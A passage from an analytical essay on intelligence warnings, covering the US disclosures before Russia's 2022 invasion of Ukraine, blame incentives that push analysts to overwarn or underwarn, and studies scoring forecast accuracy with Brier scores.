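Russia may have postponed the attack. Vadym Skibitskyi, the deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that Putin had postponed it three times, most recently in mid-February, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Putin postponed attack on Ukraine three times, FSB insisted on it* (2022). A former head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service said the attack was planned for 16 February, in Espreso's *Putin wanted to attack on February 16, but was almost persuaded*. But Skibitskyi's chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said that Putin decided to invade only on 23 February, according to Ukrainian News Agency. American officials likewise told The Intercept (2022) that Putin made no final decision until just before the attack.

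These accounts are compatible if Putin had told his army to be ready by certain dates without committing himself to any of them, much as Hitler did in the winter of 1939–40. The 16th would then have been a real date in the Russian plan, but Putin would not yet have decided to go to war. The published evidence can't settle this because it consists of officials' statements and includes no Russian orders.

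One quiet day should not have changed many minds. Suppose an ally thought on 15 February that an attack had a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of the month, and that a quarter of this chance fell on the 16th. After a quiet 16th, the chance should have dropped only to about 53 percent. Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russia would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision, so nothing that happened on the 16th could count against its judgment.

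According to Jones, American officials first gave a date, then a vaguer range, and finally stopped giving dates, and the changes raised concerns about crying wolf.

### Why Kyiv, Paris and Berlin were unconvinced

The doubters mostly accepted that the troops were there, since anyone could buy satellite pictures of them, but they disputed the warnings about what Russia meant to do with them.

Fatigue from the spring is easiest to see in Kyiv. On 25 January the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said that the threat had not changed significantly in eight years, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). Three days later he told parliament that Russia had about 130,000 troops around Ukraine, compared with roughly 126,000 in the spring. He called the Western reaction "disproportionate", according to The Kyiv Independent. His statements sound like habituation in a country that had lived with Russian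 troops on its border since 2014.

But troop numbers were a poor basis for comparison. Russia was now sending forces to Belarus, within reach of Kyiv. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Reznikov*, Reznikov himself called this the only military difference from the spring. Russia had also sent medical units and blood supplies towards the border. American analysts had seen the spring build-up end quietly too, and that experience made them watch more closely.

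The missed dates may have had some effect in Berlin. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in 2023 that the Americans and British had got the timing right after earlier mistakes. He had a reputation to defend, because he was in Ukraine when the invasion began and reportedly needed special forces to get him out. But French and German officials had already doubted the warning at a NATO briefing in mid-November, before any predicted date had passed.

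Another reason for distrust was the false American intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the war of 2003. Critics repeatedly brought it up, along with the unexpectedly fast fall of Kabul in 2021, according to Associated Press' *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, acknowledged at the UN Security Council on 17 February that people were recalling earlier intelligence that had not been borne out. Iraq probably mattered most because allies who remembered 2003 wanted to see the raw evidence, and Washington would not share all of it. But Iraq cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada, like France and Germany, stayed out of that war, yet its ambassador to NATO accepted the American account in November, as did the British and Baltic ambassadors.

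French and German officials doubted the warnings mainly because they read Russia's aims differently. At the November briefing, they said Russia had too few troops in place to occupy Ukraine. Others there thought the build-up was an exercise or a way to frighten Kyiv. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence staff, later said his intelligence services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options.

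Those who doubted the warnings were right about how much an invasion would hurt Russia, but they assumed that Putin saw this too. American analysts, like Moscow, expected Kyiv to fall quickly, so they could see why a calculating leader might invade. Overestimating the Russian army may have helped them predict the war.

Ukrainian planners also misjudged the form of the attack. They expected the main effort in the Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting since 2014. Gustafson and colleagues write that the planners took the Russian forces north of Kyiv for a diversion and considered the ground there unsuitable for an offensive. In the first days of the invasion, Russian forces outnumbered the defenders in the north by 12 to 1.

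President Volodymyr Zelensky also feared economic panic, which affected what he told the public rather than what he believed. He said in August 2022 that if he had told Ukrainians in October 2021 to store food and save money, the country would have lost $7 billion a month, people would have fled, and the Russians "would have taken us in three days" (Khurshudyan, in *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*). The $7 billion is the top of his range for monthly losses during the war, so it is probably too high for a warning alone. The invasion scares still did damage, which estimates cited by Gustafson and colleagues put at more than $15 billion.

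Because of this fear, the calm that officials in Kyiv showed in public is poor evidence of what they privately thought. Budanov later said they had told people the situation was under control to protect the exchange rate and stop money from leaving the country. In November he had predicted an attack in January or February. Reznikov had also told parliament that Russia would most likely be ready to escalate by the end of January, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intelligence says late January most probable time for Russia's escalation*.

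Zelensky seems to have doubted the warnings. In the interview he said both that "we believed there will be an invasion" and that nobody could have believed in a war like this one. An adviser close to him said he thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

He also complained that the warnings were vague and came without the weapons he needed. The complaint about vagueness is fair for November, when American officials told his foreign minister to expect a large attack but gave no details. It is weaker for January, when Burns told him that Russia intended to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, where Russian troops landed on the first day of the invasion.

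The risk of panic was a good reason not to alarm the public, but a weaker reason to delay quiet military preparations. General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the commander-in-chief, wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance. According to Babel, he prepared for a full-scale invasion and hid his plans from the president.

### What publication achieved

The warnings helped most by preparing allies. After a month of briefings, Washington reached a bargain with the allies who doubted the intelligence. They could keep disputing it if they planned for an invasion in case it was right. In return, Sullivan recalled, the United States would take diplomacy seriously (LRT's *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022)). Planning sanctions takes little effort, so by the cost-loss rule the bargain made sense even for a government that thought an attack unlikely. Just before the invasion, several countries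 agreed to impose sanctions, and the intelligence had strengthened the case in London for sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles.

But much of this came from classified briefings and might have happened without publication. NATO allies finally convinced French military intelligence, for example, with information they passed to it on the evening before the attack.

Publication probably helped more against Russian pretexts. Russia still staged them, such as a car bombing in the Donbas that it blamed on Ukraine, but people had already heard that such stories were coming. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Preemptive, public US strikes winning intelligence war with Russia* thought a convincing staged attack would have given some audiences a reason to believe Moscow. Russia may also have dropped other planned provocations because Washington had described them, though nobody outside Moscow can tell.

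The claim that publishing the intelligence delayed the invasion is harder to support. Blinken was convinced that it did, and Representative Turner told The Independent that it had slowed Putin. Jones agrees and cites intercepts in which Russian officers were disturbed to see their plans made public.

The intercepts show that Russia noticed the disclosures, but not that Putin changed the date because of them. The last of the four conditions for a self-negating warning is the only one without evidence. Skibitskyi's account of the three postponements, as summarised in Ukrinform's *Putin postponed date for full-scale invasion of Ukraine three times*, mentions Putin's long consultations with his defence minister and chief of staff but not the American disclosures. Unfinished preparations, the weather or the Beijing Winter Olympics, which ended on 20 February, could also explain a short delay.

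### Why it did not deter Putin

The warnings may have failed to deter Putin because he had already decided to invade. Burns left Moscow in early November believing this, and a person involved told the BBC that Putin felt he had "a closing window of opportunity" (BBC's *Ukraine*). If they were right, the disclosures came a month too late.

But the CIA said in classified reports in December and January that Putin had not yet committed himself. If this was correct, the public warnings had almost three months to influence him and failed for reasons other than timing. Exposing the plan did not change his calculations. He expected a quick victory and thought Russia could withstand sanctions. Biden had also said early on that the United States would not fight Russia in Ukraine (Michigan Public (2022)).

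Releasing intelligence about a planned attack might stop an attacker who depends on surprise, but it did not stop Putin, who thought he could win without surprise. Gustafson and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that governments can never treat such releases as part of a strategy to deter an attack.

Deterrence also required a response from Ukraine. A large mobilisation around Kyiv might have made a quick Russian victory look less likely, although Zelensky feared it would give Putin an excuse to attack. Instead, shortly before the February exercises in Belarus, Reznikov said that the likelihood of significant escalation was still low (Ukrinform's *Likelihood of major escalation by Russia assessed as low*). Putin could see that Ukraine was not fully acting on the public American warning.

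### If Russia had withdrawn

If Putin did decide at the last moment, he could have sent the troops home on 20 February. The American analysis of his preparations would have been just as good, but hardly anyone would have said so.

If Russia had not invaded, many people would have agreed with Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, who had called the warnings "hysteria" in January. Zelensky could have blamed Washington for billions of dollars in needless losses. The United States would have faced plenty of criticism, much of it about Iraq. Blinken told the Security Council that the United States would be relieved if Russia did not invade, and would gladly accept criticism.

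If Putin had withdrawn his troops before ordering an invasion, the White House would have argued that its disclosures had stopped a war. Its case would have been better than most, because it had publicly described the plan beforehand. But historians would never have found an order in the archives, and they might reasonably have concluded that the plan was a contingency and the build-up a bluff. The lack of an order is therefore weaker evidence against a warning when one man can decide on war within days.

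Gustafson and colleagues say that publishing the intelligence succeeded because the forecasts came true, and that it partly restored the reputation of American and British intelligence after Iraq. That recovery depended on Putin's decision to invade. It also drew attention away from the same services' serious error in expecting Kyiv to fall within days, a mistake that would have stayed hidden if Putin had withdrawn his troops instead.

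General Eric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, lost his post in March 2022, reportedly over insufficient briefings on the threat to Ukraine. If Russia had withdrawn its troops without invading, he might have been admired for keeping calm, as Zeira was in Israel after May 1973.

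## Blame and the incentive to warn too much or too little

Officials can lose their posts over a missed warning, as General Vidaud did. This gives intelligence services an incentive to overwarn, meaning to warn at a lower probability than the national interest justifies. French military intelligence had this incentive and still warned too little.

### The argument for overwarning

The argument rests on a blame asymmetry, a difference between the blame for a missed warning and the blame for a false alarm. It runs as follows:

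1. A missed attack is public, and an inquiry usually follows.
2. A false alarm leaves little to investigate, and people soon forget it.
3. Analysts know this and try to avoid blame.
4. They therefore warn at a lower probability than the country's interests justify.

Suppose a missed attack costs an analyst in Teland's service 50 units of blame and a false alarm costs 1. If the probability of attack is p, the analyst does better by warning whenever

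50 × p > 1 − p

which is when p is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. For the country, suppose that failing to prepare for a real attack does nine times as much harm as preparing for one that never comes. By the same calculation, the country's threshold is 10 percent. (This is the cost-loss rule for a mobilisation that costs a tenth of the damage it would avert.)

At a 5 percent chance of attack, the analyst expects 2.5 units of blame for staying silent and 0.95 for warning, so the analyst warns. If the cabinet mobilises in response, the country's expected loss is 0.95 units, compared with 0.45 if the cabinet does nothing.

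The three premises are not enough to support the conclusion, however. Missed attacks do more harm than false alarms, so they should bring more blame. If the ratio of blame were 9 to 1, matching the harm, the analyst would warn exactly when the country wanted a warning. At 4 to 1, missed attacks would still bring more blame, but the analyst would stay silent until the chance of attack reached 20 percent, which is too high. Analysts warn too much only if the blame is more lopsided than the harm, and both ratios are hard to measure.

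### What inquiries investigate

Missed threats seem to attract more investigation than false alarms. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) reviews five critiques of American intelligence from the 1990s. One followed the failure to warn of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, two followed India's unexpected nuclear tests in May 1998, and another said analysts had often detected dangerous weapons programmes years late. As Davis describes them, none of the five started from a false alarm. He adds that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful strategic warnings.

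The main exception is the American estimate of October 2002, which judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably had chemical ones. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had asked to explain the mistake, said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about these weapons and made 74 recommendations. The US Senate, Britain, Australia and Israel also held inquiries.

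So a false alarm can bring as much blame as a missed attack. But this one had helped to justify a war, and the invading army could then search the country. After most false alarms, nobody can check the warning against the opponent's files.

### Who remembers a false alarm

Officials who receive a false alarm often remember it, even though the public may forget. Elazar lost influence after no war came in May 1973, and sceptical allies were still bringing up Iraq when Washington warned them about Ukraine in 2022. An analyst who wants ministers to listen next year also has to count this loss of credibility. If it raises the analyst's penalty for a false alarm from 1 unit to 5.6, the analyst's private threshold for warning rises from 2 percent to about 10, the same as the country's.

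A warning does not give complete protection from blame, either. Davis concludes from the public record that, in the months before September 2001, intelligence agencies repeatedly warned that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, and that many responsible officials believed them. Critics still blamed the agencies for not discovering the plot itself. If a warning reduces the blame for an attack only from 50 units to 30, the analyst avoids 20 units of blame by warning, rather than all 50, and the private threshold is almost 5 percent.

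### From September 2001 to Iraq

In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe American intelligence as the ball in a game of "accountability ping-pong". Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it lowers its threshold for warning. This produces false alarms and a reputation for crying wolf, so the agency raises the threshold again and risks another miss. It keeps moving the threshold without getting any better at telling real threats from harmless activity.

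Their main example is that critics faulted the agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the September 2001 attacks, and then for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq. Critics also changed their minds about secrecy. After 2001, reformers pressed agencies to share data, and the CIA drew criticism for staying off a shared network. In 2010 a soldier in Iraq copied thousands of confidential documents from that network and gave them to WikiLeaks, after which the CIA's decision looked wise.

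If blame for the 2001 attacks lowered the agencies' threshold for warning, their assessments of Iraq should have become more alarming soon afterwards. The record fits this only loosely. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) saw a break between the assessments made before 2002 and those made from then until the war. But it also reported that in early 2002, months after the attacks, the agencies still thought war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capacity. They became much more alarmed only in that October's estimate.

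An earlier mistake about Iraq itself seems to have mattered more. In November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they found that it had been much closer to having one. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, this discovery strongly influenced their assessments through the early 1990s and afterwards. Analysts came to demand evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some took contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them.

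British assessments show a similar drift before 2001. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, from Britain's Iraq inquiry, quotes an earlier review that linked suspicions from 1995 to 1998 with "over-cautious or worst case" estimates. The British committee did not always tell readers when it was giving them the worst case.

These examples support the idea that a miss can lower a service's threshold for warning. But the effect was slow and uneven, since American agencies said as late as 1997 that they had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

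A lower threshold also explains only part of the error, because analysts who cannot tell good evidence from bad will make mistakes wherever they set the threshold. Nearly all the reporting on mobile biological weapons plants came from a fabricator code-named Curveball. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996.

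Fear of another miss does not explain the estimate's confident tone either. An analyst afraid of missing a threat could have warned that Iraq might well have weapons without sounding certain. The acting head of American intelligence admitted in 2004 that the main judgments had not been adequately qualified, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) suggests that unusual certainty can arise when leaders who use intelligence to win public debates press analysts for firm conclusions. Some senators thought officials had pressured analysts over Iraq. The WMD Commission found no evidence of this, and the analysts it interviewed denied it.

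Critics attacked the agencies for opposite errors, as Tetlock and Mellers say, but there is little evidence that blame for the first caused the second. Tetlock and Mellers describe this cycle as a possibility and do not measure any agency's threshold for warning.

### Vague warnings as protection

An analyst can also avoid blame by being vague. "Marovia could attack if the border talks fail" is not wrong if nothing happens, and after an attack the analyst can cite it as proof of foresight. Suppose such a sentence brings its author 10 units of blame if the attack comes and none if it doesn't. It is then always safer for the analyst than silence, and safer than a clear warning whenever the chance of attack is below 1/11 (about 9 percent). The analyst would start giving clear warnings at nearly the right probability of attack for the country, but the cabinet would receive a vague warning in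 all the remaining months, however peaceful.

Tetlock and Mellers argue that an agency facing unpredictable blame will rationally write estimates that nobody can prove wrong. They invent a typical paragraph about North Korea, in which the regime will quite likely continue its threats, its policy might shift sharply towards either confrontation or conciliation, and the risk of a coup will peak early. The agency could claim to have foreseen almost anything that followed. Readers also interpret such language very differently, and could take "quite possible" to mean one chance in ten or seven in ten.

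Agencies give other reasons for avoiding numbers, saying that they imply too much rigour and that a unique event has no meaningful probability. Tetlock and Mellers reject the complaint about rigour but take the one about unique events more seriously, because a single outcome cannot refute a 90 percent forecast. They answer that a long series of forecasts can still show how accurate an agency is. They infer the agencies' motives from the incentives, but an analyst who writes "possibly" may just be unsure.

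Giving a probability avoids both vagueness and false certainty, and it may also preserve trust. In Bolton and Katok's main experiment, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could either pay a fixed cost or risk a larger loss. Some saw the probability of the loss in each round, and others saw only advice based on it. The table shows how often students made the best choice based on the forecast when it differed from their usual choice.

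| | Saw the probability | Saw only the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Protection was expensive** | 88% | 62% |
| **Protection was cheap** | 94% | 68% |

False alarms made students less likely to follow later forecasts of this kind, and the effect was larger when the students saw only the advice. The advice worked better when it told them to make their usual choice. But the loss occurred in about half the rounds, far more often than countries suffer attacks, and no forecaster in the game had a reputation to protect.

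In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2020) present a mathematical model of a forecaster who chooses when to make a prediction and knows how competent he is, though his audience does not. Across a broad class of equilibria, any prediction hurts his reputation in the short run, and a late one hurts it more, while silence slowly improves it. An analyst who cares mainly about his short-term reputation therefore has a reason to say nothing, which is the opposite of what the argument for overwarning predicts.

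### The price of acting

Leaders are under even more pressure to wait. A former American intelligence officer writes in The Cipher Brief that a policymaker who acts on a mistaken warning suffers visible, personal losses in political capital and relationships, while one who ignores a correct warning shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors. This is one practitioner's impression, but it fits Davis's account of 2001, in which officials believed the strategic warning but were unwilling to accept the political and economic consequences of acting on it.

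Suppose Teland's prime minister would get 30 units of blame for ignoring a correct warning and 20 for acting on a false one. The prime minister's private threshold for mobilising is then 20 ÷ 50, or 40 percent. If the analyst's threshold for warning is 2 percent, Teland gets too many warnings and too little action. At a 25 percent chance of attack, for example, the analyst warns and the prime minister does nothing, although the country would be better off mobilising. Investigators who counted only the warnings would conclude that the intelligence service had done its job.

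### Experiments on reluctance to warn

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fear of blame discourages people from warning about unlikely disasters. Its ten studies had 5,342 participants in total.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5 percent chance of a new and extremely dangerous virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. The researchers told half of them that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous. On a 1-to-7 scale, the public group was less willing to warn than the anonymous group (an average of 4.56 versus 5.25) and more concerned about blame (4.12 versus 2.90).

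Another 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm that had either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were about the same. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously when the storm was unlikely (an average rating of 3.67) than when it was likely (3.24). The 381 participants in a Chinese version were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases.

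The researchers also surveyed 498 elected local policymakers in the United States. Each imagined being the only person who knew of a threat to the municipality's revenue, either a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million or a 99 percent chance of losing $1 million. They then chose how to publish a warning in the local newspaper, on a five-point scale from anonymity to signing their names. The average was 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one, a small but statistically reliable difference. Policymakers in both groups leaned towards signing.

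In a further study, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences imagined warning society and the government about risks from advanced AI. Some risks were unlikely but severe and others likely but moderate, and the researchers were told that both kinds were equally important to prepare for. They worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely risks, with an average of 3.56, compared with 2.96 for the likely ones. These averages measure worry, and the researchers might still have given the warning.

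People have some reason to worry. In another of the studies, judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified if the disaster did not happen, although the outcome could not change what the warner had known. This is outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out.

These experiments are good evidence that fear of a false alarm can discourage warnings, but weaker evidence that it does so in intelligence services. All the warnings were imaginary. The local policymakers were also the only people who knew of the threat, so nobody could have blamed them for staying silent. After an attack, an inquiry would ask Teland's analysts what they knew and why they did not report it.

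### When each pressure dominates

Analysts are most likely to warn too much when warning is their job, an inquiry would expose their silence and someone else bears the burden of the response. A recent miss probably strengthens this tendency, although the Iraq record is weak evidence for it. People are more likely to warn too little if nobody expects them to speak, their evidence is speculative and they would be the first to raise the alarm. Caviola and colleagues found that participants were much more willing to warn once others had done so.

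The size of the threat matters too. The punishment for missing an attack is limited, since the analyst can lose only one job, but the harm from the attack can be enormous. The analyst who warns at 2 percent therefore warns too often about minor threats and too rarely about catastrophic ones.

| Threat | Harm of failing to prepare, compared with preparing needlessly | Country's threshold | An analyst who warns at 2% |
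|---|---|---|---|
| **Border raid** | 4 to 1 | 20% | Warns much too readily |
| **Invasion** | 9 to 1 | 10% | Warns too readily |
| **Destruction of a city** | 999 to 1 | 0.1% | Stays silent too often |

A service could therefore raise too many alarms about border incidents and still say too little about an unlikely catastrophe. Telling its analysts to warn more often, or less often, about everything would correct one of these mistakes and make the other worse.

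### Judging reasoning, outcomes or both

The usual remedy is to judge analysts on their reasoning rather than on what happened. This is fair for a single warning, because one quiet month is weak evidence that the warning was wrong. But someone has to decide what good reasoning is. Tetlock and Mellers point out that American agencies trained analysts in techniques whose benefits nobody had demonstrated, and that managers may give higher marks to analysts they agree with.

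Outcomes can also teach people to forecast better. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Earlier research had suggested that holding people responsible for outcomes harms their judgment, but this study found long-term benefits. An agency could therefore review the reasoning behind each major warning and judge outcomes only over many forecasts. Because attacks are rare, most of these forecasts would have to be about lesser events, such as whether Marovia will call up reservists by June.

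Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to state numerical probabilities and score them with a rule that penalises exaggeration and understatement equally. Leaders would then decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If they thought even a 1 percent risk intolerable, they could defend that view in public without pressing analysts for a higher estimate. Politicians may resist, because few want to admit that they would tolerate any risk of missing an attack on a city. The first agency to publish its scores would also reveal its mistakes while its rivals kept theirs hidden.

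Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously. This might help outside experts if someone can check their credentials without revealing their names. It would help Teland's service less, because its analysts already write in secret and its reports carry the authority of the whole institution. Regularly asking every expert which risks worry them should work better, because nobody has to volunteer an alarm and the record shows which dangers each expert left out. Experts may protect themselves by listing every danger they can think of, but asking for a probability beside each item would make this harder. It could also protect experts from blame, since study participants blamed a mistaken warner less if the warning included the probability of the disaster.

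None of this gives a prime minister a reason to act. An article in The Cipher Brief proposes putting a named official in charge of turning warnings into action, so that someone is answerable for doing nothing. If that raised the blame for ignoring a correct warning from 30 units to 180, and the blame for acting on a false one stayed at 20, the official's threshold for action would fall from 40 percent to 10 percent, the same as the country's. If the blame for ignoring a correct warning rose further, the official would mobilise too often.

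## Measuring the accuracy of intelligence warnings

Judging analysts on their forecasts, as Tetlock and Mellers propose, requires a way to score statements such as "a 15 percent chance of attack". Meteorologists developed one decades ago, but intelligence services have seldom followed them. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) wrote in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that American intelligence had never systematically checked how accurate its estimates were.

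### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If Teland's service is well calibrated, attacks follow about 15 percent of the warnings that give a 15 percent chance of attack. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine a meteorologist who gives a 10 percent chance of rain every day in a place where it rains one day in ten. The forecasts are right on average, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The meteorologist lacks discrimination, the ability to tell rainy days from dry ones, which d′ measures.

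The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and lower is better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Analysts get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an analyst thinks an attack is 15 percent likely, the expected score, where lower is better, is 0.1275 for saying 15 percent, 0.1375 for saying 5 percent and 0.25 for saying 50 percent.

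When events are rare, a forecaster who never warns scores well on a simple count of correct calls, as the British researcher who denied every year that war was coming would have done. Suppose, as before, that Marovia attacks in 20 of 1,000 months and that Teland's service raises 116 alarms, 18 of them correct. In the table, each alarm counts as a prediction of attack.

| What the service says | Months called correctly | Brier score |
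|---|---|---|
| **0% every month** | 98% | 0.0200 |
| **2% every month** | 98% | 0.0196 |
| **15.5% with an alarm, 0.2% without** | 90% | 0.0172 |
| **100% with an alarm, 0% without** | 90% | 0.1000 |

The Brier score instead ranks the useful service, which catches 18 of 20 attacks, above one that never warns, provided that it gives each alarm a realistic probability. If it presents the same alarms as certainties, its score is five times worse than that of the service that never warns.

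The useful service's Brier score is better by only 0.0024, because nearly all the months are quiet and easy to predict. Yet if Teland mobilised on every alarm, it would spend $23 billion over those months and avert $72 billion of damage. The Brier score doesn't reflect how much a mistake costs, so a small difference in scores can accompany a large difference in value.

Scores also depend on how predictable the subject is. The best possible forecaster would score 0.25 on coin flips and about 0.07 on whether the top card in a shuffled deck is an ace. Friedman and Zeckhauser think comparing these scores would be as unfair as comparing the survival rates of heart surgeons' and orthopedists' patients.

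### Forecasts in finished reports

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) is the largest published study of real intelligence forecasts. It covers nearly seven years of reports by 15 Canadian government analysts working on the Middle East and Africa. The analysts put a probability beside each forecast in the internal version of a report and removed it from the finished one. Two outside experts later determined what had happened, and 1,514 of the forecasts had clear outcomes.

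The average Brier score was 0.074. An analyst who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. They explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best experts in an earlier study of political forecasting.

The analysts erred mainly by being too cautious. Events they called likely happened more often than they had estimated, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the analysts' probability estimates further from 50 percent would have cut the typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to under 5.

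Such a correction would be dangerous for warnings of attack. In the version that uses the analysts' own scale, 75 percent becomes 90 and 10 percent becomes zero. Teland should mobilise at a 5 percent chance of attack, so a service that rounded 10 percent down to zero would keep the cabinet from mobilising when it should. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own record.

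Few of the Canadian forecasts can have been warnings of surprise attack. The constant forecast's score of 0.240 means that either about 40 or about 60 percent of the events happened, whereas Marovia attacks in 2 percent of months. One of the sample forecasts, however, gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. If an analyst had given no chance to a war that then broke out, the average score would have risen by less than 0.001, so a service could miss a major war and still report an excellent score.

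The analysts also chose what to forecast, and some of their forecasts were too vague to score. About 16 percent used words such as "could" or "might" without a number, and about a fifth of the numbered forecasts had unclear outcomes. The average score rose to 0.097 when the researchers gave the unnumbered forecasts a probability of 50 percent, and to 0.090 when they gave partial marks for the unclear outcomes. Both are still good scores, so the result did not depend on leaving these forecasts out.

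Most intelligence services don't record numerical probabilities, even internally. For *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) therefore asked readers what probabilities the wording implied. An American estimate of 2007 said that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq, and five readers took this to mean a probability of between 70 and 85 percent that they would not be. When readers disagree widely about a sentence, the researchers conclude that readers learned very little from it.

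Experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged whether each event had happened. One expert said the Iraq forecast had proved false, and another could not answer because nobody had defined "major driver".

The researchers applied this method to ten documents and could determine the outcomes of 144 events. Of the 34 events that readers rated about 80 percent likely, 28 happened. Of the 15 rated about 60 percent likely, only 7 did, though a number that low would occur by chance about one time in five even if the ratings were accurate. On average, the stated certainty differed from the actual frequency by about 10 percentage points, and the forecasts were slightly overconfident.

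Lehner and colleagues had expected worse results, since experts in many fields overrate their own accuracy. The study is good evidence that outsiders can score vaguely worded forecasts. It provides little evidence about how accurate intelligence agencies are, because only two of the ten documents came from American intelligence and the other eight came from the commercial publishers Jane's and Stratfor.

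### What officials believe before they read a report

The beliefs of people who receive warnings seem to be much less accurate. Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, most of them military officers studying at four staff colleges and similar schools. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, and together they made more than 60,000 judgments.

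When officials said they were 90 percent sure of a statement, it was true less than 60 percent of the time, and they were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they were completely certain. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to every question. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but they were far too sure of their answers, which cancelled out this advantage.

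A randomly chosen group first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier officials had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read this (lower scores are better). The gain is worthwhile for so little effort, although 0.274 is still worse than the score from answering 50 percent every time.

The officials also leaned towards false positives: they were too ready to believe a statement was true. Friedman tested this by asking some officials to estimate the chance that the Nigerian group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average estimates should add up to at most 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent in 244 of them.

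The officials overrated whichever statement they were asked about, so the direction of the error depends on the question, and the result does not show that they lean towards raising alarms. Officials may answer a few points too high when asked how likely Marovia is to attack, and also when asked how likely it is that the troops are only on exercise. Asking for the probabilities of attack, exercise and bluff together, and making them add up to 100 percent, should reduce the problem. Friedman recommends weighing several explanations at once for this reason.

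The survey's respondents answered quickly and individually, mostly about current facts such as military spending. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, and managers and colleagues reviewed their drafts. These differences could explain why the respondents were too sure and the Canadian analysts too cautious. The choice of questions matters too, because a survey that includes many questions with surprising answers will make anyone look overconfident. But the respondents were even more overconfident on the survey's smaller set of forecasts than on its questions about facts.

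Of the studies Friedman reviews, Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates is the closest to strategic warning. The early judgments were quite overconfident, and later ones were better.

No country is attacked often enough to run a similar check on warnings of attack alone. Teland's service would raise about 14 alarms in ten years. Even if no attack followed any of them, the service might still be sound, because a service whose alarms each have a 15.5 percent chance of being real would raise 14 false alarms in a row about 9 percent of the time.

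### Accurate and too late

A forecast can have a perfect Brier score even if nobody receives the warning in time. In 2015, American intelligence agencies learned that Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic Party's computers, and correctly identified who they were. An FBI agent telephoned the party that September and reached a general help desk. A staff member doubted the caller was really from the FBI, and the party did not cooperate fully until June 2016, the month before WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails. Ikani grades the analysis in this case a full success and the communication a significant failure.

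Ikani grades analysis, communication and receptivity separately on the same five-grade scale: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure and complete failure.

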